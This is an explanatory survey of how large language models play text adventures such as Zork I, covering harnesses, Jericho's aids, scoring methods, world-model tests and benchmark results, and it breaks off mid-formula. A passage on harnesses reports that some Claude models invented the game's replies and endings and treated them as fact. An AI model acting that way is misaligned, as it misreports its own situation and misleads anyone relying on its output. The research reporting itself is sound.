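# How well large language models play text games, and what the results show about them as agents

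## What a text game is and how a model's play is scored

A text game describes a situation in words and waits for the player to type a command or pick one from a list. After each command, the game updates its imaginary world and prints the result. Text games, also called interactive fiction or text adventures, became popular in the early 1980s, above all through *Zork*, which programmers at MIT wrote in 1977 and the company Infocom sold from 1980. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Infocom's adventures can take a person more than 30 hours and hundreds of exact commands.

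A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Text games use words for both input and output, so a model can play them without a camera, a mouse or any special training. Since 2023, researchers have had models play these games to learn how well they work as agents, meaning how well they pursue a goal over many actions and adjust to the result of each one.

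### Fifteen steps of *Zork I*

In *Zork I*, the first of three games that Infocom made from the MIT original, the player hunts for treasures underground and carries them back to a trophy case in a white house. In *Interactive Fiction Games*, Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019) published a transcript of one of their learning programs playing it. The transcript begins as follows, and each step is one command and the game's reply.

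| Step | Command | What happens | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open mailbox | There is a leaflet inside | 0 |
| 2 | take leaflet | The player now carries it | 0 |
| 3 | south | South side of the house, all windows boarded | 0 |
| 4 | east | Behind the house, where one window is slightly ajar | 0 |
| 5 | open window | The gap is now wide enough to climb through | 0 |
| 6 | west | The kitchen | 10 |
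| 7 | west | The living room, with a rug, a sword, a lantern and the trophy case | 0 |
| 8 | push rug | A closed trap door appears | 0 |
| 9 | open cover | A staircase leads down into darkness | 0 |
| 10 | take all | The player picks up the sword and the lantern | 0 |
| 11 | down | The trap door slams shut overhead; it is pitch black | 25 |
| 12 | turn on lantern | A damp cellar with two ways out | 0 |
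| 13 | south | The edge of a chasm | 0 |
| 14 | east | A gallery with one painting left on the wall | 0 |
| 15 | take paintings | The player now carries the painting | 4 |

After fifteen steps the player has 39 of the game's 350 points.

The parser is the part of the game that turns a typed command into an action or rejects it. The parser of *Zork I* has a vocabulary of 697 words and is fairly forgiving. For example, it interpreted "cover" in "open cover" as the trap door. Other parsers are stricter, and each has its own verbs. Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018) note in *TextWorld* that nearly every game accepts "take" and "go" but only some accept "tickle" or "bribe", and they count guessing the right wording among the genre's biggest challenges.

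Choice-based games remove that challenge, because the player picks the next action from a printed list or, in the closely related hypertext game, clicks on a link. The list is far shorter than the set of commands a player could type. Hausknecht and colleagues calculate that a vocabulary of 700 words allows 700⁴, or about 240 billion, four-word commands. A parser would accept perhaps 100 million of those, and perhaps a hundred would change anything in the situation at hand. A list also shows the player what is possible. For example, a menu that included "push rug" would reveal that the rug in the living room of *Zork I* matters, which the player can't learn from anything in the room.

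### The harness

A language model cannot operate a game itself, so a program called a harness passes it the game's text, adds instructions, notes or tools, and sends its commands back to the game. The simplest harness sends the model some instructions and the opening scene, extracts the command from the model's answer, enters it into the game, adds the command and the game's reply to a running record, and sends the whole record to the model again. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses only three sentences of instructions. They tell the model that it is playing a text-based game and should finish it with the highest score, that it should answer with a single short phrase, and that it can try the command "help" when stuck.

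The record grows with every step, and it has to fit into the model's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). If each step adds 200 tokens, then after 500 steps the model reads 100,000 tokens before it types its next command. Over the whole game it has read 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 500), or about 25 million tokens, and 25 such games would bring the total to about 625 million. Phan and colleagues, who ran 25 games of up to 500 steps each, report that each model read 428 to 569 million tokens in the runs without hints and wrote at most 10 million. They could afford this because providers store the unchanged part of the record and charge less for reading it again.

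Some harnesses keep less of the history. One from the blog Entropic Thoughts gives the model only its own latest notes and the result of the last command. *zork-bench* (Aiken, 2026) lets models write notes and draw a map, or gives them a finished map at the start.

Harness choices can matter more than the choice of model. Cui and colleagues found that several recent Claude models, when asked for a bare line of text, often wrote more than one command. They invented the rest of the game, including its replies and endings, and then treated it as fact. Claude Opus 4.8 did this in 478 of 1,100 audited responses. In matched runs, its average score was 38.9% when it submitted commands through a dedicated tool and 5.3% when it did not. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) also treats sensitivity to the harness as a general feature of game results.

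### The formal model

Researchers describe a text game as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step without seeing the full state of its world. Côté and colleagues write it as (S, T, A, Ω, O, R, γ). Steps 5 and 6 of the example show what each symbol stands for.

- S is the set of states. The state sₜ holds everything that is true in the game at step t: the player is behind the house, the window is ajar, and the lantern is in the living room, where the player has never been.
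- A is the set of words from which the player builds a command cₜ, such as "open window".
- T gives the probability T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, cₜ) that the command leads to a particular next state. Opening the window leads to a state that differs only in the window. Elsewhere in *Zork I* chance plays a part.
- Ω is the set of observations, the texts that the game can print.
- O gives the probability O(oₜ | sₜ, cₜ₋₁) of a particular text, given the state and the last command. After "open window" the game prints a line about the window and nothing about the lantern.
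- R is the reward, here the change in score: 0 for opening the window and 10 for climbing through it.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

The player's task is to maximize the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. A test that adds up points at the end weights early and late points equally, which is the same as setting γ to 1.

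The game is partially observable because the player sees only the texts so far, never the state sₜ, and two different states can produce the same text. Côté and colleagues give the example of a locked blue chest, whose description is the same whether or not the player picked up a blue key earlier, though the right command depends on whether they did. The reply "Taken." may refer to a key or to an apple. So a good player has to use the whole history o₀, c₀, o₁, c₁, …, oₜ to choose the command cₜ. For a language model in a plain harness, that history is the text in its context window.

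The player has to explore because useful facts are hidden until it looks. Before step 8, a living room with a trap door and one without look the same. Points are a poor guide to where to look, since most games award them only once every 10 to 20 steps, even to a player who makes no mistakes. The player also has to remember the map as well as the objects, and the map can be confusing because going north and then south does not always lead back to the same room.

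Planning matters because some actions cannot be undone. The trap door closes behind the player at step 11, and a player who had skipped "take all" at step 10 would be in the dark without the lantern. *Zork I* also limits how much a player can carry, so the player cannot avoid this problem by taking everything. In many games, a careless action can lead to a dead state, a position from which the player can no longer win, often without any warning from the game.

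### Jericho and the help it can give

Infocom wrote its games for people, so a researcher who wants a program to play them needs a way to send commands, read the score and restart the game thousands of times. Hausknecht and colleagues built Jericho to do this. It is a free interface that connects programs to several dozen human-written games, including *Zork* and the horror story *Anchorhead*. It complements TextWorld, by Côté and colleagues, which generates new games with a chosen number of rooms, objects and required commands. The two test different things because the puzzles and language of human-written games follow no common grammar.

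Jericho can also make the games easier. Hausknecht and colleagues call these aids "handicaps" and ask researchers to report which ones they use:

- a fixed random seed, so that the same commands always have the same results;
- saving and loading, so that a program can return to an earlier position;
- the game's own vocabulary and its command templates, such as "put ___ in ___";
- the object tree, an internal table of what is where, including the player;
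- a valid-action list, which holds the commands that would change something now.

Templates shrink the search considerably but still leave about 115 million possible commands in *Zork I*, which has 237 templates with at most two blanks each (237 × 697²). The valid-action list reduces these to a handful. To produce the list, Jericho saves the game and fills every template with every pair of objects in reach. It then tries each resulting command, checks whether the object tree has changed, and restores the saved game. With ten objects in reach, that can mean 23,700 trial commands before the player makes one move. *Language Decision Transformers with Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments* (2023) points out that this makes play much slower and that the player faces a different set of options in every state. The method also occasionally misses a command whose effect does not show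 up in the object tree.

The larger problem for a test of reasoning is that the list reveals actions the player would otherwise have to think of. In the recorded game above, "push rug" was one of the nine entries listed for the living room. Cui and colleagues measured the effect with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on TextWorld's cooking games. It scored 18% with their bare instructions, 32% when the prompt contained the command templates, and 39% when it contained the valid actions. The player can get the templates by typing "help", but finding that out is part of playing.

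Saved games also help models. When Phan and colleagues let models return to any earlier step, the stronger ones got more than 10 percentage points further. It is harder to call this an unfair advantage, because people who play these games save all the time.

### Agents before language models

Before language models, the usual approach was reinforcement learning, in which a program plays the same game repeatedly and learns to favour commands that led to reward. Most such programs learn a Q-value for each command, which estimates the total future reward if the player gives that command now. *Language Understanding for Text-based Games Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) introduced LSTM-DQN, which built each command from a verb and an object. The survey *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (2017) reports that LSTM-DQN completed 96% to 100% of the quests in two games. However, the program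 never had more than 222 commands to choose from.

Scores were low on human-written games. Hausknecht and colleagues tested four programs on Jericho and averaged each program's share of the maximum score across games. Random commands scored 1.8%. NAIL, which relied on hand-written rules and played each game once without aids, scored 4.9%. TDQN, which learned to fill in templates, scored 6.1%, and DRRN, which chose from the valid-action list, scored 10.7%. DRRN, the program that played the fifteen steps above, had practised on each game for 1.6 million commands and still averaged only 32.6 of 350 points on *Zork I*. On five games, none of the four programs scored any points. A language model in a harness, by contrast, starts with a great deal of general knowledge and usually no practice on the game.

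### Ways of scoring

Most of these games keep score themselves, and the raw points are the easiest result to report. But they are little use for comparing results across games, because the maximum score is 600 in *Spellbreaker*, 7 in *Zork III* and 1 in *9:05*.

Dividing a player's points by the game's maximum gives a normalised score that researchers can average over many games, though it behaves oddly in some of them. *Adventure* starts the player with 36 of its 350 points, so a player who does nothing scores 10%. In *Zork III* each point adds 14 percentage points, and in *9:05* the only possible scores are 0% and 100%.

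Some evaluations divide a model's score by a human's, so the result depends on which human they choose. Aiken gave newcomers an hour with *Zork* and found that they got no further than the models did, and one Claude Sonnet run got further than they did. Most models would score near 100% relative to those players, but only a small fraction of that relative to someone who knows the game by heart.

A player's score can also misrepresent how close it is to finishing the game. After step 15, DRRN dropped the painting on the gallery floor and left. It had already earned four points for picking the painting up, so its score did not change, even though a player needs that painting in the trophy case to finish. Some testers therefore count checkpoints instead. Phan and colleagues measure "game progress", the share of labelled milestones on the way to the ending that a player has reached.

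An invented game illustrates the difference. To relight a lighthouse, the player must find the key, enter the tower, fill the lamp with oil and light it. Each step is worth 10 points. Six old coins on the beach are also worth 10 points each but aren't needed to finish the game, so the maximum score is 100. Ann finds the key and five coins, scoring 60. Ben collects no coins but finds the key, enters the tower and fills the lamp, scoring 30. A human tester once scored 50.

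| Measure | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Raw points | 60 | 30 |
| Share of the maximum | 60% | 30% |
| Share of the human's score | 120% | 60% |
| Checkpoints reached | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Game completed | no | no |

Ann leads on the first three measures and Ben on the fourth. If Ben now lights the lamp, he wins the game with 40 points, still 20 fewer than Ann. Suppose Ann had burned all the oil in a hand lantern while searching for coins. She would be in a dead state, meaning she could never win, but no number in her column would change.

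Choosing checkpoints also takes judgement. If the tester splits "finding the key" into three smaller checkpoints, Ann's score rises to 3 of 6 and Ben's to 5 of 6, and the gap between them shrinks from 50 percentage points to 33. A player who finds a route the tester did not think of may get no credit for it. Counting completed games avoids these problems, but Ann and Ben get the same score until one of them wins, and on hard games every model may score zero.

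Studies also differ in whether they report the final score or the best score reached during play. Gerrits (2026), in *Playing With AI*, records the points at the end of each run of *Zork I*, after any deductions for setbacks. Phan and colleagues use the highest progress at any moment, and Cui and colleagues report the highest score. A player who does well and then dies looks better when the highest value is used.

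### Step limits, repeated runs and difficulty

Every step costs money, so testers limit the number of steps, and low scores under a short limit are partly due to the limit itself. Cui and colleagues measured this effect by replaying walkthroughs, which are lists of commands that complete a game. Their *Zork I* walkthrough earns 18% of the points after 50 steps, 29.1% after 100, 77.4% after 300 and 100% after 400. A model with 50 points at step 100 therefore has 14% of the maximum score but about half of what the walkthrough has earned by then. Points come even more slowly in *Anchorhead*, where the walkthrough earns 11% after 100 steps and 64% after 500.

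Scores also depend on how many steps a player gets and which commands count as steps. Hausknecht and colleagues gave their learning programs 100 steps per game and did not count commands that had no effect, while NAIL and the random player had 1,000 steps, with every command counted. For language models, Entropic Thoughts' *Haiku 4.5 Playing Text Adventures* suggests limiting the money spent rather than the number of turns, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs six times as much per token as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The author had not yet tried this.

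Luck affects scores more than many result tables show. In Entropic Thoughts' *Evaluating LLMs Playing Text Adventures*, the same tester listed early achievements for seven games, counted how many a model earned within a turn limit, and ran Gemini 2.5 Flash several times on each game. Its six runs of *So Far* scored 14%, 57%, 71%, 71%, 71% and 0%, a standard deviation of 32 points. If two models each played five runs with that spread, each model's average would have a standard error of 32/√5, or about 14 points, and the difference between the averages would have a standard error of about 20 points. A 15-point lead on *So Far* is therefore almost no evidence that one model is better, though it would be decisive on *Lost Pig*, where the standard deviation was 3 points. A small spread doesn't guarantee a good test, however, since results on *For a Change* varied little because the model made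 almost no progress.

Five runs per game is common. Gerrits uses that number, as do Cui and colleagues. For BALROG, another collection of games, Epoch AI lists 5 to 25 runs per task.

Finally, games differ in difficulty, and an average hides which ones a model played. The tester at Entropic Thoughts dealt with this by linear regression, which treats each score as a sum:

score = baseline + (effect of the model) + (effect of the game) + chance

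The later of the two articles uses *9:05* as the reference, with a game effect of 0. The effect is −0.25 for *Lost Pig*, −0.35 for *Lockout* and −0.45 for *Plundered Hearts*, so a typical model scores 45 percentage points lower on *Plundered Hearts* than on *9:05*. If one model averages 50% on *9:05* and *Lost Pig*, and another averages 40% on *Lockout* and *Plundered Hearts*, adding back the average difficulty of each pair gives 62.5% for the first model and 80% for the second, which puts the second model ahead.

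When all models play the same games equally often, the correction has no effect on the differences between models, because the regression gives exactly the same differences as plain averages. This was the case in the tester's first comparison, which covered 17 models on four games. The regression also assumes that a hard game lowers every model's score by the same number of points, which cannot be true near 0% or 100%. The tester said that the method "may or may not be valid" and that four games were too few to separate most of the models. Claude 4 Sonnet began 9 points ahead of the baseline model, GPT-5 Chat. Adding three more games cut the lead to 2 points, and the tester suspected that the prompt was the reason, since it had been tuned with Claude 4 Sonnet playing *9:05*.

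## Zork I: from ChatGPT in 2023 to reasoning models given a guide

Tsai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?*, tested ChatGPT on *Zork I* a few months after OpenAI released the chatbot. A person, rather than an automatic harness, pasted the game's text into the chat and entered ChatGPT's choice in the game. Each message also included Jericho's list of valid actions, because ChatGPT often refused to suggest a command without it. When ChatGPT named several commands, the person used the first.

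ChatGPT's training data evidently included text about *Zork I*, which is a form of contamination (training data containing a test or text about it). ChatGPT described the hunt for treasure, though it added an evil wizard who does not appear in the game. But it could not recite the solution, and when the researchers asked for a walkthrough, it made up one in which the player opens the mailbox a second time and finds the brass lantern inside.

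### Learning the map from a walkthrough

Tsai and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT could form a world model of the game. A world model is an internal representation of a world's layout and how it responds to actions, and it can be used to predict the results of untried actions. They typed the first 70 steps of a correct walkthrough into the chat, with the game's replies, and asked ChatGPT to remember where the places were relative to each other. Then they asked where certain moves would lead and how to get from one place to another.

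One question was how to get from the cellar to the gallery. The correct route is south and then east, as in steps 13 and 14 of the recorded game above. ChatGPT was right that the player should pass through the room "East of Chasm" and then go east, but it gave the first move as north. It had also said, correctly, that the troll room is north of the cellar, so its answers put both rooms in the same place.

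Some questions used moves from the walkthrough, and others used the reverse of those moves. For example, a player who has gone from the cellar to the gallery can infer that going west and then north leads back. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Question | Steps | All | Seen in the walkthrough | Unseen (reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where do these moves lead? | 1 | 55.4% | 75.0% | 29.1% |
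| | 2 | 31.3% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| | 1 or 2 | 42.5% | 62.1% | 18.5% |
| How do you get there? | 1 | 57.7% | 65.6% | 45.0% |
| | 2 | 22.8% | 38.7% | 3.8% |
| | 1 or 2 | 39.4% | 52.4% | 21.7% |

Tsai and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had not learned a world model and relied on superficial memorization. The gap between the last two columns supports this conclusion, because a player with a good map could use it in both directions and would do about as well on reversed moves as on the originals.

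But ChatGPT did much better than guessing on the unseen one-step routes. There are ten possible moves (eight compass directions, up and down), so guessing would be right 10% of the time, and ChatGPT was right 45% of the time. Simple accumulation of errors would also produce much of the drop from one step to two on the destination questions. If a player gets each seen move right 75% of the time, it will get two in a row right about 56% of the time (0.75²), and ChatGPT managed 50%. For unseen moves the same calculation gives 8%, and ChatGPT managed 10%. These results suggest that ChatGPT had a partial map, or a rule about opposite directions that it applied only sometimes.

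ChatGPT's score of 3.8% on unseen two-step routes is the least certain of these results. The percentages for the route questions fit a test of 109 questions, 26 of them on unseen two-step routes. If so, 3.8% is a single correct answer. A guess would be right 1% of the time (one in 10 × 10), so guessing on all 26 questions would produce at least one correct answer about 23% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁶). ChatGPT was clearly bad at these questions, but the test can't show whether it was better than chance.

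Another problem is that reversing a move does not always return the player to the previous location. In the recorded game, the player goes east from the south side of the house to get behind it, but going west from there leads into the kitchen, not back to the south side. Tsai and colleagues do not report checking their reversed moves in the game, so they may have marked some correct answers wrong.

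### The same test with GPT-4

Some of the same researchers soon repeated the test on a larger scale and fixed this problem. In *MANGO*, Ding, Fang and colleagues (2024) recorded which moves led where in 53 mazes from the games in Jericho. They tried every reversed move in the game and discarded those that did not lead back. This gave them 21,046 destination questions and 14,698 route questions.

GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT in early 2023, did about as badly as before. On the route questions that it and GPT-4 both answered, it got 15% right when the walkthrough had covered the route and 3% when the route included reversed moves. GPT-4, the next generation, got 58% and 48% right. Its typical mistake was to invent a room or a connection partway through, after which the rest of its answer was wrong too.

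The larger study also suggests that the original chat may have understated ChatGPT's ability. Ding and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 with a context window of 4,096 tokens, enough for the first 70 steps of *Zork I*. In the 2023 chat, ChatGPT commented on the player's moves as it read them. Those comments also took up space, so the beginning of the walkthrough may have dropped out of the context window before the questions began.

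People find these questions surprisingly hard. Student members of the team got 82% of 31 route questions right, but they needed notes or a drawn map and took half an hour per question on average. It would therefore be wrong to compare a model that answers at once with a person who sees the map in their head.

Ding and colleagues then tested whether knowing the map helps with play. They picked 284 moments when the best command was a move and asked each model to choose from the valid actions. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose better when the prompt listed which directions led to which nearby places. The walkthrough already contained much of this information, so the models were failing to extract it. Later models still had this trouble. In *Wishbringer*, another Infocom game, Phan and colleagues found that most models struggled to get back down a cliff they had just climbed, even though they only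 had to reverse their moves.

### GPT-4 as a simulator of text games

A map is only one part of a world model. The other part is the transition function T in the formal model above, which determines what happens when the player acts. Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on this part in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* by having it take the place of the game. They gave it the full current state, the player's action and usually a description of the rules, and it had to produce the next state. Because it received the true state each time, it did not need to remember anything.

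The data came from 31 small games about science and everyday tasks, such as mixing paint or running a bath. Wang and colleagues recorded 76,369 transitions and tested GPT-4 on 2,954 of them. They separated the direct effect of an action from changes that then happen in the game world on their own. If the player turns on a tap above a cup, the direct effect is that the tap is on, and the later change is that the cup fills with water. The table shows GPT-4's best result across prompts.

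| What GPT-4 had to predict | When something changes | When nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| The direct effect of the action | 77.1% | 90.2% |
| What the world then does on its own | 49.7% | 93.8% |
| Both at once | 59.9% | 73.9% |

The figure for both at once can be higher than the one above it because many actions have only a direct effect. GPT-4 handled simple on-or-off properties well but made most of its mistakes on properties that required arithmetic, common sense or science, such as the temperature of an object that is heating up. It correctly predicted the score and whether the game was over 92.1% of the time when it had the rules and 61.5% when it didn't.

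Four of the researchers predicted transitions from five games and got 80% right, compared with 49% for GPT-4. The usual gap is probably smaller, because these were the games on which GPT-4 had done worst.

Wang and colleagues point out that a simulator's errors accumulate. A simulator that is right 59.9% of the time would get ten steps in a row right less than 1% of the time (0.599¹⁰). This matters a lot if a model has to imagine a long plan from start to finish, but much less in a real game, which prints the true result after every command. A player with a poor simulator can still do well by adjusting its plan after each result.

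GPT-4 is now an old model, and simulation has become its own research field. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, can serve as effective simulators. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites work in which extra training made simulation much more accurate, though the gain depended on the environment and on which behaviour the training covered.

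The best models still fail about half the time on harder tests. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models the full history of an agent's actions and asked them to predict the environment's next response. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 49.57% of 1,632 tasks. When a change had to carry over to other objects that depended on it, the 20 models averaged 5.1%. These scores are not directly comparable with GPT-4's earlier 59.9%, because the tasks are different and the models no longer receive the true state before each prediction.

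### Playing without a guide

As they fed ChatGPT the walkthrough, Tsai and colleagues also kept asking it what the player's next goal should be, and they judged 17 of 70 answers to be good. For example, when the player had looked at two sides of the house and found no way in, ChatGPT suggested finding one. A more typical answer came in the living room, where it suggested examining the sword and perhaps getting the lantern. The player does need the lantern, but Tsai and colleagues counted this answer as a next action and not a goal. Their question didn't specify how large a goal should be, and nobody compared ChatGPT's answers with a person's.

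They then let ChatGPT play the game. The table compares its scores with those of earlier programs, including NAIL and DRRN from the previous section. RC-DQN and KG-A2C are two other reinforcement-learning programs.

| Player | Practice on *Zork I* | Points out of 350 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | none | 10 |
| ChatGPT with reminders of its earlier actions | none | 15 |
| ChatGPT with help from a person | none | 35 |
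| ChatGPT with both | none | 40 |
| NAIL | none | 10.3 |
| DRRN | extensive | 32.6 |
| RC-DQN | extensive | 34.0 |
| KG-A2C | extensive | 38.8 |

A player gets ten points for climbing into the kitchen. ChatGPT often lost track of what it had done, so reminding it of its last command and its score helped a little. Having a person step in helped more. At one point ChatGPT was in the kitchen with a list of 16 valid actions and replied that there was nothing to choose. The person repeated the request, pointed out that there were directions other than "up", and finally asked which directions were on the list.

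With this help and the reminders, ChatGPT reached 40 points in 45 steps. Tsai and colleagues say this put it ahead of the best existing systems, but those systems played without a person's help. Even the tie with NAIL overstates ChatGPT's ability, since NAIL had no list of valid actions. The researchers published one chat record for each condition, so each ChatGPT score probably comes from a single game.

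Three years later, models could type their own commands, but most still did not get far. Gerrits ran versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini 40 times for up to 500 moves, without giving them a list of valid actions. They averaged roughly 10% of the points, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached about 75 points. Half of the runs used a long prompt with advice from the game's manual, but they scored no better than the others. Extended thinking did not raise scores either. But with only five runs per setting, Gerrits could have missed a moderate improvement.

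The models made several kinds of mistakes. ChatGPT 5.2 kept returning to the mailbox it had already emptied. In the maze, Claude dropped its lantern to mark a room and later walked into a dark area without it. Gerrits takes such behaviour as evidence that the models cannot monitor their own thinking.

One of Gerrits's examples of a failure to learn is less clear. Claude had to drop a painting and a bag before it could climb a chimney from the underground to the kitchen, because the game lets only a lightly loaded player through. It reached the trophy case with nothing to put in it, then went back down through the trap door, which slammed shut. Claude had used the trap door before, which is why Gerrits calls this a failure to learn, but going down was a sensible way to get back to the painting. The failure was one of planning, because Claude knew roughly where everything was but didn't then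 carry the treasures up the chimney in smaller loads.

The lack of a map does not seem to be the main obstacle. Aiken ran models for 500 turns with no map, a map they drew themselves, or a complete map. Most found fewer than half of the rooms and only a couple of treasures. The models explored at rates similar to one another when they drew their own maps, but with the complete map some did much better than others. Aiken suspects that the full map took up too much of the context window.

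Aiken also saw signs of memorization. In the Loud Room, which repeats the player's words until the player types "echo", some models typed it immediately. His harness can therefore change the facts of the game, turning the jewelled egg in a tree into a pot of gold under a mushroom. He has said he will report on this version separately.

Smaller experiments gave similar scores. *Agentic AI gets lost*, a 2026 essay, describes ten attempts by ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a web browser. The best scored 40 points, and the essay concludes that the agent had nothing like a world model of *Zork*. The agent also had to deal with pop-up advertisements on the page, so its score doesn't measure only its grasp of the game. A reader reported that Claude finished the game when given it through a command line. According to Claude's own account, it used puzzle solutions from its training data and a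 little information from the web, but mapped the maze by marking rooms. This single informal report suggests that the browser may have caused much of ChatGPT's difficulty.

The blog post *Stuck in the Maze* describes two small models that ran on a home computer and mostly scored 0 or 10, even when shown the valid actions. One walked in circles in the maze and never dropped an object to mark its path. The post also reports that a common setting that discourages repeated words made a model less likely to enter "go north" twice in a row, even when that was the way out.

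### Playing with a guide

*Can language models save us from the drudgery of playing video games?* reports a set of runs, last updated in April 2026, in which each model received the manual and a full guide to completing *Zork I*, plus a map if it could read images. A human player got the same material. The prompt told the models to collect all the treasures in as few actions as possible. The limit was 200 actions, or 400 for stronger models.

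A guide removes most of the discovery from *Zork I*. The player no longer has to suspect that there is something under the rug or guess what to type in the Loud Room. But parts of the game depend on chance, so the player cannot just copy out the commands. It has to keep track of its place in the guide, notice when the game has departed from it, and find a way back. The guide also makes contamination less important, since every player has the solution in front of it.

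Even with the guide, small departures from it were enough to derail three models, because they did not correct them. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the guide closely but had picked up the leaflet from the mailbox at the start. The extra object would have made its load too heavy for the chimney, and the rest of its run went badly. When the author added an instruction to drop the leaflet and ran the model a few more times, it reached 98 points, more than any other model at the time. DeepSeek's chat model met the troll without the sword, tried to fight it with the lantern, and then quit the game. GPT-4o mini dropped its lantern just before going through the trap door and waited in the dark until its actions ran out.

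The reasoning model o3-pro did much better, scoring 222 of 350 points in 348 actions and mostly recovering from its mistakes. It had kept repeating the same commands until the author removed a command filter from the harness, so the harness affected the result here too. The human player scored all 350 points in 360 actions, with two small blunders. o3-pro took about six and a half hours and cost $79 at the listed rates, while the person needed half an hour.

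With a guide, o3-pro scored 63%, while Gerrits's models averaged 10% without one. These results don't establish that the guide caused the difference, because the models and harnesses also differed and each model with a guide played only one counted run. The o3-pro run does show that a model from 2025 could mostly follow a long plan for several hundred actions.

The page gives conflicting accounts of the result for a newer model, gpt-5.4-pro. The table lists 15 points after 400 actions. According to the text below it, this was the best run so far, and the model almost finished the game but could not complete it because it had died earlier, which costs 10 points. Early in the run, the model entered the kitchen and the cellar, which together earn 35 points, so one death would have left it with at least 25. The 15 is therefore probably an error, but the page gives no other score for the run.

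## SmartPlay and AgentBench: GPT-4 on short games

A player of *Zork I* has to explore, remember, plan and guess the right wording, so a low score does not show which of these a model does badly. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2023) tried to separate such abilities in *SmartPlay* by testing models on six short games that require different skills.

| Game | The player's task | Step limit | Past steps in the prompt | Main abilities, according to Wu and colleagues |
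|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | Find the better of two slot machines | 50 | 50 | Understanding odds, learning from results |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Exploit an opponent with fixed habits | 50 | 50 | Understanding odds, learning from results, following rules |
| Tower of Hanoi | Move three disks to another peg, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 30 | 30 | Planning, reasoning, recovering from mistakes |
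| Messenger | Fetch a message and take it to a goal, avoiding an enemy | 4 to 128 | 2 | Reading, reasoning, finding the way in two dimensions |
| Crafter | Survive in a wilderness and make better and better tools | 10,000 | 5 | Almost all of them |
| Minecraft | Find a type of landscape, such as a forest | 200 | 2 | Finding the way in three dimensions, coping with new worlds |

The first three games need little translation into text. After each pull of a slot machine, the model reads which machine it chose and what it received. In Tower of Hanoi, it reads three lists of numbers, one for each peg. For the other games, a program lists what is in view. In Crafter, for example, the model reads that there is water five steps to the south-west.

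Messenger is the hardest to read because its manual does not always use the same names as the game. In one example, the manual describes a plane as an enemy, a robot as a "restricted document" and a whale as the main objective. The player sees an airplane, a robot and a fish, and has to work out that the robot is the message and the fish is the goal.

The harness gives the model the manual, the recent steps and the current situation, and prompts it to think step by step. It then prompts the model to choose from a list of all the game's actions. The model therefore doesn't have to write commands that a parser can understand, but unlike a valid-action list, this list includes moves that the game will reject.

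### Scores relative to expert players

Wu and colleagues report normalised scores, in which 0 is the lowest possible result and 1 is the average of three human players:

normalised score = (model's score − lowest possible score) / (human score − lowest possible score)

Messenger scores run from −1 to 1, and the human players averaged 1. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 0.8 on the first level, so its normalised score is (0.8 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.90. The published results match this calculation, although *SmartPlay* prints the formula with the human score minus the model's score in the numerator, which would give a perfect player 0.

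| Game | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 (June 2023) | text-davinci-003 | Claude | Bard | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Messenger, level 1 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| Messenger, level 2 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
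| Crafter | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Minecraft | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Here text-davinci-003 is an older OpenAI model, Bard was Google's chatbot, and Llama 2 13B is a small open model from Meta.

The three human players, who included some of the researchers, knew the games and the interface very well, so a score of 1 represents expert play. Each of the three played Tower of Hanoi, Crafter and Minecraft only once.

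Mid-range scores can look better than they are, because guessing earns more than 0. In the bandit game, the score is the number of rounds in which the player picks the better slot machine. A random player picks it in 25 of 50 rounds on average, and the human players picked it in 45, so guessing gives 25/45, or 0.56. The same calculation gives 0.39 for rock-paper-scissors. By this standard, text-davinci-003 learned nothing about its opponent in rock-paper-scissors, and Llama 2 13B did slightly worse than chance in the bandit game.

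GPT-4 was well above chance in both games and close to the experts. It also did well in Messenger and fairly well in Tower of Hanoi. In these games the prompt gave the model nearly all the information it needed, either because it contained the whole record or because the current description was enough to choose a move. But *Game Reasoning Arena* (2025), which introduces a newer test of this kind, reports that when GPT-3 and GPT-4 were tested on GameBench, a set of nine board, card and social games, even the best models often did worse than random play.

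GPT-4 fell far short of the experts in Crafter and Minecraft. Oddly, Llama 2 13B matched GPT-4 in Minecraft despite doing badly at everything else. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning about three-dimensional space is hard for all the models. They often saw a model walk north for a while and then back south. However, the prompt contained only the last two steps, so the models might have backtracked because they had no record of where they had been before that.

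### Whether a game isolates an ability

Wu and colleagues list nine abilities: understanding long texts, reasoning, following instructions, planning, generalising, understanding odds, learning from interactions, handling mistakes and spatial reasoning. They gave each game a degree from 1 to 3 or 4 for each ability, and then calculated a model's score for an ability as a weighted average over the games:

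ability score = Σ (degree × normalised score) / Σ degree

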